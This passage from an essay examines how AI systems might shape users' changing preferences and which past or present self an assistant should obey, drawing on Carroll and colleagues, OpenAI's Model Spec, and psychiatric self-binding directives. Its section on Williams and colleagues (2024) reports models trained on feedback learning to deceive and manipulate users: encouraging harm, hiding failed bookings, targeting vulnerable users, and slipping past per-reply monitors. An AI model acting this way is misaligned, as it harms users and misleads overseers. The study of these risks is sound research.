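Derek's case shows that initial reward is unsafe, even though the AI gains nothing by changing the standard it must meet. By his original values, the best thing the AI can do is make him a poet, but as a poet he scores every further step at −10. The objective can also lock in the values a person starts with. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his values, the AI would keep him one, and if he lost interest, it would draw him back in. Asking him again every year might not help, because the altered Bob would ask for the same treatment.

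The argument for final reward is that people usually judge best in hindsight, but the AI can shape that hindsight. Even with only one step, influencing Bob earns the AI a reward of 100 from the person he becomes, while leaving him alone earns it 10.

Only two of the eight objectives leave both men alone whichever self a designer might favour, and both do so by inaction. Inaction may not be right for Derek. Carroll and colleagues treat pushing him into poetry as undesirable, but someone who believes an ambition can matter more than happiness might want the encouragement.

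Designers could settle these cases by deferring to one privileged self if they knew how to choose it. Some proposals use an imaginary self who knows more and thinks more clearly, but nobody can observe what such a self would want. Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any general formula could choose correctly. In their example, Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would make her energetic and glad of the nudge. Tired Diana scores nudges at −100 and inaction at 10, while energetic Diana scores nudges at 100 and inaction at −100.

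Those are exactly Bob's numbers. Many people would side with energetic Diana but with original Bob, and no formula based only on the numbers can support both choices. A designer would need to know something else about the two changes, such as how the AI caused them.

### Acting only when no self would object

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to permit good influence without deciding in advance which influence is legitimate. The AI may follow a policy only if every reachable self scores it at least as high as inaction. "Reachable" means that the AI could bring that self about by some course of action. If EU_θ is the total reward that a self in cognitive state θ would expect from a policy π, the condition is

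EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ.

From the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it cannot improve for any self without making it worse for another.

This works well for Taylor, who is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and a teacher. An AI could persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but every self agrees that staying stuck is worst, so persuading Taylor either way passes the test. The objective doesn't determine which career the AI should recommend, since choosing between them would mean favouring one possible self.

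In most of the other examples, vetoes leave inaction as the only option. Original Bob vetoes conspiracy theories, and tired Diana vetoes the nudge she would later be glad of. If an AI could persuade the woman to have a child, her present self would veto the persuasion, no matter how strongly the four later selves would approve.

The condition also gives a veto to selves who will probably never exist. Suppose an assistant could, through some strange campaign, turn its user into someone who resents all reminders. That possible self would block an ordinary reminder to take medicine, even if the assistant did not intend to run the campaign. An AI with more ways to change people can create more possible selves, so the condition permits it fewer actions. Carroll and colleagues admit that the objective is very cautious. They suggest that when no action meets the condition, designers should ask whether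 to build the system at all.

### Which possible selves should vote?

A narrower electorate would give fewer selves a veto. The strictest limit would count only selves who will exist whatever the person chooses. In the parenthood case, only the present self would vote, and she decides against having a child. The limit works better when the choice doesn't affect later wishes. If the woman will want to live near her sister whether or not she has children, her future selves can vote on where she should live.

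But this limit excludes future selves exactly when a decision will affect them most. The woman will presumably still be alive at 50, and only some of her wishes depend on the choice. It seems odd to ignore everything she might feel about parenthood at 50 because there are two possible answers. Carroll and colleagues report that the philosopher Krister Bykvist held instead that we should consider the people we could become and how each would judge the world they would live in. They reply that this assumes we can trust those later judgments, which is doubtful if an AI may have shaped them improperly.

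Another limit is to count only the selves who would have arisen without the AI, as the natural shifts objective does. This stops an AI from creating its own supporters. It is hard to apply to the woman deciding alone, because there is no outside influence to remove. Even when there is an AI, designers must define what its absence would mean. Social media researchers have compared recommendation systems with chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all, and each comparison could give a different "natural" user.

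The selves who would have arisen naturally may also have poor values. Bob's friends could make him a conspiracy theorist without an AI. And people often use a tutor or a therapist because they want to change in ways they wouldn't manage alone. In the clickbait example, this limit makes matters worse, because without clickbait the user would have stayed trusting, and a trusting user scores clickbait highly. The system therefore keeps showing clickbait to satisfy the user's trusting self, who no longer exists.

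A more promising limit is to count only selves who changed through a legitimate process. Carroll and colleagues recount a debate about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges that they are better off. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the nudge might have manipulated that judgment, and suggested requiring the person to approve of the nudge both before and after it.

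Giang, who wants to care more about frivolity, could pass this stricter test by spending time with his friend Gail. Bob fails it, as he should, but so do Diana and a woman who would come to love parenthood after dreading it. Approval both before and after a change is therefore better treated as a sign that the change is legitimate than as a requirement.

The test also depends on which two moments we compare. An AI could change someone's politics in twenty small steps, each acceptable to the person just before and just after it, leaving them with views the first self would have found appalling. ParetoUD avoids this because the first self judges the whole course of changes.

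To decide whether a change was legitimate, a designer would also need to know what caused it. Deception and concealment would count against it, and accurate information that the person asked for would count in its favour. Carroll and colleagues' model records which cognitive state follows which, but its reward functions cannot directly score a change from one set of values to another. Someone who objects to being manipulated, whatever the result, can express this only indirectly, through the scores they give the AI's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such preferences to the model, but that would help only if the person's earlier and later selves agreed about what counts as manipulation.

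### Models that learned to win approval

Even without a plan to change anyone, an AI can learn that influencing people is rewarded. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training could teach a language model to manipulate people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. In each round, the experimenters trained the model on this feedback, then collected new conversations with the updated version. They used 128,000 opening prompts across four settings.

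| Setting | What tended to win approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | support for something harmful the user wanted to do | encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | hiding the error | claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | the user trying it and enjoying it | leave out the risks |
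| Political questions | agreement | endorse even extreme views |

Before this training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

The advice setting is closest to the parenthood case. The simulated users began undecided about, for example, whether to try smoking. If they tried it, they had a good experience and might rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to steer them towards the choice that would make them approve. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic because they had stipulated that the harmful choice would go well.

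In the other settings, the model mostly won approval by flattering users or hiding facts from them, without changing what they valued. The experiment is strong evidence that training on approval can reward manipulation, but it provides little evidence about whether such training leads to lasting changes in people's values. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to make the model much more harmful. No real users took part, but Williams and colleagues point to a study from about the same time by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

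A model can learn to manipulate users even when few of them are vulnerable. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others appeared independent. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and to behave appropriately with everyone else. The result also held when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

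The experiment compared different people, but a model could plausibly learn to tell one person's moods apart in the same way. Someone might give high ratings to honest advice in the morning and to flattery when lonely at night. A model trained on all these ratings could then treat each self differently, and the morning self might never notice.

The usual safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even until they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests and so made the model look safer than it was. Even without such examples, training on user feedback often left scores for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged. The tests don't resemble the conversations in which the model had learned the harmful behaviour.

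Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model still manipulated users. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had worked, it raised doubts about the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather at the destination. Such a remark could be honest advice in another conversation, so a monitor that judges replies one at a time might miss the manipulation.

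The model's explanations were no more reliable. When the experimenters let it reason privately before replying, it almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. They had not trained it on this private reasoning. These passages don't prove that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But a model's claim that it changed someone for their own good is weak evidence that the change was legitimate.

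## Which self today's assistants obey, 2025 and 2026

An assistant that never tried to change Alice would still have to choose between her January instruction and her June request. Some developers now publish rules for such conflicts. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, rank highest, followed by OpenAI's system messages, instructions from the developer who built the application, requests from the user, and default guidelines. If instructions at different levels conflict, the model should follow the higher one. It should also ignore an instruction that is "superseded by an instruction in a later message at the same level".

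When a user's wishes change, this is present-self rule, the moving dictatorship in which each self decides while it is present. Alice's two messages have equal authority, so the one from June cancels the one from January. She doesn't need to mention the earlier message, because a later one can supersede it just by contradicting it. OpenAI also tells its models never to refuse a request unless this chain of command requires it, so once January's instruction has lapsed, the assistant has no grounds for withholding the burger.

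OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025, mainly to add principles for users under 18, and again in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the chain of command in either revision, so the rule probably still stands.

### Where an earlier wish still counts

OpenAI's Model Spec puts some limits on rule by the present self. When a model can't tell whether a user is following up or changing the subject, OpenAI wants it to assume that the earlier context still matters if that is plausible given the time between messages. If Alice asks for recipes without dairy and five minutes later asks for a birthday cake recipe, the cake should contain no dairy. If she asked for the cake six months later, the assistant would have more reason to check whether she still avoids dairy.

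OpenAI's rule that later instructions override earlier ones makes no exception for rules that users set in advance. Suppose someone writes, "Quiz me on Spanish verbs and don't tell me the answers, even if I beg." Begging then looks like a later instruction that cancels the earlier one. But OpenAI also tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction, and this user plainly foresaw the begging. A model could reasonably hold back the answer at first, then give it if the user says the quiz is over.

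Similarly, when a request seems to conflict with what the user otherwise wants, models should ask before taking an action that could have bad consequences. If Alice orders a burger in June, her January instruction is a reason to ask whether she has changed her mind. If she explicitly tells the assistant to disregard that instruction, it has little left to clarify.

Earlier agreements have more force when an assistant acts on its own. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to book a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations. Once the user agrees, the assistant must keep to these terms. If the trip turns out to cost $4,200, it must ask the user, even if it is sure they would want to pay. The agreement does not bind the user's later selves, who can raise the budget at any time.

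OpenAI's models also have a duty towards the user's long-term interests. They may politely object to a request that seems to conflict with those interests, while remaining "respectful of the user's final decisions". An assistant can therefore speak up for January's Alice, but it cannot overrule the Alice making the request. OpenAI goes further on emotional reliance, with a root-level section added in October 2025 that discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant. Users cannot switch this section off.

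The chain of command offers one way to bind a later self. In another example, a developer tells a mathematics tutor to give hints instead of solutions. If a student tells it to ignore those instructions, it should keep giving hints, because the developer outranks the user. OpenAI notes that one person can fill both roles. If Alice built her own meal-ordering assistant in January and wrote the ban on fast food into its developer instructions, those instructions would outrank anything she typed as a user in June. She could still edit them or order the burger through another service.

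| Rule in the Model Spec | What happens when the user's wishes change | Who rules |
|---|---|---|
| Later user message against an earlier one | the later message wins | present self |
| Agreed limits on a task | they hold until the user explicitly changes them | a mixture |
| Concern for long-term interests | the assistant may object, then complies | present self, after hearing the case against |
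| Developer instruction against a user request | the developer instruction wins | earlier self, if the user wrote both |
| Root rules | nothing | neither self |

Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution distinguishes three "principals" whose instructions Claude must weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. These distinctions help when a company and its customer want different things, but they can't settle Alice's case by themselves, because she is the same end user in January and in June.

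### From written rules to actual conversations

Written rules are an incomplete guide to what assistants do. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new rule, for example, or a model may learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason. The Model Spec also covers only the model, whereas an assistant's memory is part of the surrounding product.

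January's Alice may have no say at all if her instruction no longer reaches the model. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, the system cuts it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material. Users may not know which parts the model still receives. The form of the old material matters too. Under OpenAI's rules, an instruction has the authority of the message that contains it, and quoted text has none by default. If a memory system passed on January's instruction as a quotation, the model would treat it as information about Alice and would not be required to follow it.

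An assistant that has forgotten a user's earlier instruction can behave just like one that remembers it but obeys the present self, so a test of assistants with long memories has to distinguish the two. Suppose an assistant places Alice's burger order in June in 90% of conversations, whether or not she gave her January instruction. The instruction has had no effect. If the assistant can repeat the instruction when asked, it remembered what Alice said in January and followed her June request anyway, but if it can't, its obedience in June is evidence only about its memory. A test that rewards following the most recent preference would reward both kinds of assistant equally.

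A good test would also vary what the earlier self said. A later preference should normally replace "I prefer salads", but "refuse if I ask for burgers" is an attempt to prevent that. An assistant that let a later request override both would score well on noticing change but fail everyone who had asked to be held to a plan.

Short tests are unlikely to reveal such differences. With its 2026 article, OpenAI released a small set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that much of the research on how people interact with computers comes from single-session experiments. An experimenter can plant two contradictory messages in one session, but can't observe a preference changing over half a year.

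### What people with bipolar disorder ask for

Some of the best evidence on whether people want an earlier self obeyed comes from psychiatry. In a self-binding directive, a person who is well instructs clinicians to overrule their refusal of treatment during a future severe episode of illness. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed an online survey they had sent to the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK.

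Of the 565 people who answered the question about directives in their own words, 463 (82%) were in favour. Of these supporters, 411 gave as their main reason that illness distorts their thinking and decisions. Another 65 people rejected the idea. Some doubted that directives would work in practice, some said their thinking was still valid when they were unwell, and some saw a threat to human rights. The remaining 37 were ambivalent, mostly because of practical problems with writing directives and carrying them out.

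This is strong support for letting an earlier self overrule a later one, but the reason for it doesn't cover every case. The supporters wanted clinicians to follow the self who could think clearly, and didn't claim that earlier wishes deserve obedience because they came first. That reasoning might apply to Alice if she orders fast food only when exhausted, but it wouldn't apply to Blandine, who was thinking clearly when she gave up music for physics.

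Episodes of illness also end. The person's selves before and after the episode may approve of the treatment, so a majority vote and Bratman's no-regret condition could both support the directive. Alice's taste for burgers may never reverse, in which case there will be no recovered self to approve of the assistant's refusal.

Most of the survey's answers probably also came from people who were well at the time, because the self who would refuse treatment is the least likely to fill in a questionnaire. The respondents had joined a charity's mailing list and chosen to write an answer, so 82% may not be the share among all people with the disorder.

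Clinicians can examine a patient before they act on a directive, whereas an assistant may have only a typed message to go on. Other people also have a larger stake in the clinical case. For *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) interviewed relatives and professionals in Germany, as well as people with bipolar disorder, about directives that can include involuntary admission to hospital. Keeping a burger from Alice doesn't require confining her, so refusing her wrongly would do much less harm, but the case for overruling her is also much weaker.

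### Friction for the benefit of a later self

Kirk and colleagues think these conflicts will become more pressing as people form lasting relationships with assistants. They describe several dilemmas within one person. The first is the trade-off between present and future selves, in which an assistant must choose between giving its user what they want now and challenging them for their long-term benefit.

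Kirk and colleagues connect this to competence, which psychologists count among people's basic needs. An assistant that writes every difficult email gives its user an easy success today, but may leave the user less able to write one next year. They suggest that designers could add "friction by design", deliberate obstacles that discourage people from relying on AI for everything. For instance, an assistant might ask for a rough draft before offering help. It could also use evidence and sound argument to help people change their habits, if they want that.

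That last condition brings back the original problem, because Alice wanted this kind of help in January and doesn't want it in June. If the assistant needs her present consent, she can switch the friction off in June. If her January consent is enough, the assistant is treating her earlier request as binding. OpenAI's rules support the first reading, since they let a model object but require it to respect the user's final decision.

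Kirk and colleagues also ask how an assistant should discount long-term well-being against present well-being, but they don't propose a rate. Any answer would have to rely on a forecast of the future self, and they suggest distrusting forecasts that come from the user's relationship with the assistant, because people may grow attached to it, feel indebted to it or want to please it. A user who says she is glad the assistant challenged her could be reporting a real benefit, or saying what she thinks a valued companion would like to hear.

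"Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" (2025) calls it "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social and emotional cues to win longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of a person's long-term well-being. The paper's proposal is most useful as a warning about which signals an assistant learns from. Having an assistant obey the present self doesn't prevent social reward hacking, because the assistant could obey every request while encouraging requests that are easy to satisfy.

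### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that designers limit how an AI may influence the way a person's preferences develop, instead of asking which self's preferences it should satisfy. In their model, a person has preferences at several levels, from immediate wants through goals and commitments to broad values. The model represents beliefs separately, so it can distinguish an Alice who has learned something about her illness from one who cares less about her health. Carroll and colleagues' "cognitive state" combined beliefs and preferences.

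The AI estimates the person's well-being over the whole course of events and tries to improve it, subject to five constraints:

1. Inner coherence: it must not cause too much conflict between the levels of preference.
2. Reflective endorsement: the person at the end must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
3. Bounded influence: it must not move preferences too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
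4. Epistemic integrity: it must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement gives the last self a veto, so it has the same weakness as Carroll and colleagues' final reward. Final Alice, soothed into being content, endorses everything. She also passes the test of inner coherence, because she has lost the commitment to health that conflicted with her wish for burgers. The test measures only disagreement between levels, which an AI can reduce by either strengthening the commitment or wearing it away.

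The other constraints must therefore protect her. If the assistant soothed her with false claims about her health, epistemic integrity would forbid it. If it used only true but carefully chosen reassurance, the main protection left would be bounded influence. Kanwal and Tran define the AI's influence at time t as

Δ(t) = distance between the average preferences at t under the AI's policy and under the baseline.

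Each Δ(t) must stay at or below a maximum, and their sum must stay within a budget. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to limit the speed of change, but the formula measures how far the person has moved from the baseline, however long that took. Suppose the maximum is 3, the budget is 12, and the person's preferences don't change under the baseline.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum | Allowed? |
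|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change, then none | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | yes |
| Gradual change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | no |

The constraint permits the sudden change, but it would at least stop an AI from changing someone's politics gradually, in many small steps. Limiting the speed of change would require comparing each step with the one before.

Averaging over possible futures before measuring distance creates another gap in Δ. If an AI were equally likely to push someone three units to the left or three to the right, the average would not move, and neither would Δ. Measuring the distance in each possible future before averaging would avoid this. Both problems look fixable, and Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch.

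Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. For Alice, a strict dietitian and an easy-going friend would give very different baselines. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's path already involves harm such as addiction.

The proposal also conflicts with OpenAI's rules about initiative. Under the Model Spec, a model may consider a user's long-term goals, but must never pursue goals that the user's instructions don't state or imply. Kanwal and Tran's AI pursues an estimate of well-being that the user never approved. Their constraints also apply to a whole course of events, so they give little guidance about a single evening. One burger would hardly alter what Alice values, so the assistant could satisfy every constraint whether it ordered the burger or refused.

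### Alice's request under four policies

Suppose Alice told her assistant in January to refuse her requests for fast food, and repeated this in March. One evening in June, she asks for a burger. She may only be tired, her preferences may have changed, or she may have new evidence that diet doesn't affect her illness.

| Policy | Tired evening | Lasting change of preference | New medical evidence |
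|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest wish | orders, against her own ranking | orders | orders |
| Obey the earlier wish | refuses, as she asked | refuses indefinitely | refuses, though the reason for the rule has gone |
| Follow the majority of recorded wishes | refuses until she has asked often enough | refuses at first, then orders | refuses at first, then orders |
| Ask, and delay any change to the rule | refuses tonight | orders after the delay | orders after the delay |

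Obeying the user's latest wish gives the right result whenever her considered view has changed. But it also means her January instruction could never have worked, since it applied only to evenings when she would ask for the opposite. A user who knew this would have no reason to give such an instruction.

If the assistant always obeys the earlier wish, Alice's January instruction to refuse fast food is effective, but she can never cancel it. She wanted to avoid fast food only for the sake of her health, so if new medical evidence showed that it wasn't harming her, refusing wouldn't serve even the Alice of January. An exception for new evidence would help, but it would also give Alice a reason to invent some when she is tired. The policy also needs a definition of "earlier". If she had asked the previous December for a burger every Friday, her oldest recorded wish would be for the burger. January's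 message has a better claim because she meant it to govern later requests, not because of its date.

Following the majority of recorded wishes makes the result depend on what counts as a vote, though it sounds fairer than either alternative. Alice has two messages on file against fast food, one from January and one from March. If each message is a vote, her first request for a burger in June loses by two to one, a second ties, and a third wins by three to two, so she can get her burger by asking three times in five minutes. If each month with a message is a vote, January and March outvote June however often she asks. Counting every month in which the January rule stood unchallenged makes the margin five to one. The assistant's designers would decide the result by choosing the unit, as with the slices of different lengths in the choice between travel and home.

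Under the fourth policy, the assistant reminds Alice of what she asked for and why, then asks whether she wants to cancel the rule. If she does, the cancellation takes effect after a week. She therefore can't get a burger to satisfy one evening's craving, but she can if she still wants one when the week is over. The assistant doesn't have to guess whether her wish will last, because she has time to change her mind. If she wants to cancel because of new medical evidence, the wait achieves nothing, but it does her little harm.

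This rule seems the best of the four for requests that users have deliberately marked as binding. Ordinary preferences don't need it, since nobody would want to wait a week to switch from salads to soups. Even for binding requests, it has drawbacks. Alice would have to go without on a terrible evening, unless the rule also included a monthly allowance. She could also ring the restaurant herself, so the delay would work only if she still wanted some help.

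Under OpenAI's default rules, an assistant could ask Alice the question but couldn't enforce the waiting period. Once she insists, her June instruction supersedes the waiting period and everything else she set up in January. A developer would have to build the waiting period into the product, where a user's message couldn't cancel it.

Someone must also decide how long the delay lasts. June's Alice would choose no delay, while January's Alice could choose ten years if she distrusted her later selves enough, giving the earlier self control. A developer could let users set the delay up to a maximum of, say, a month, which would outlast most cravings without holding anyone for long to a life they no longer want.
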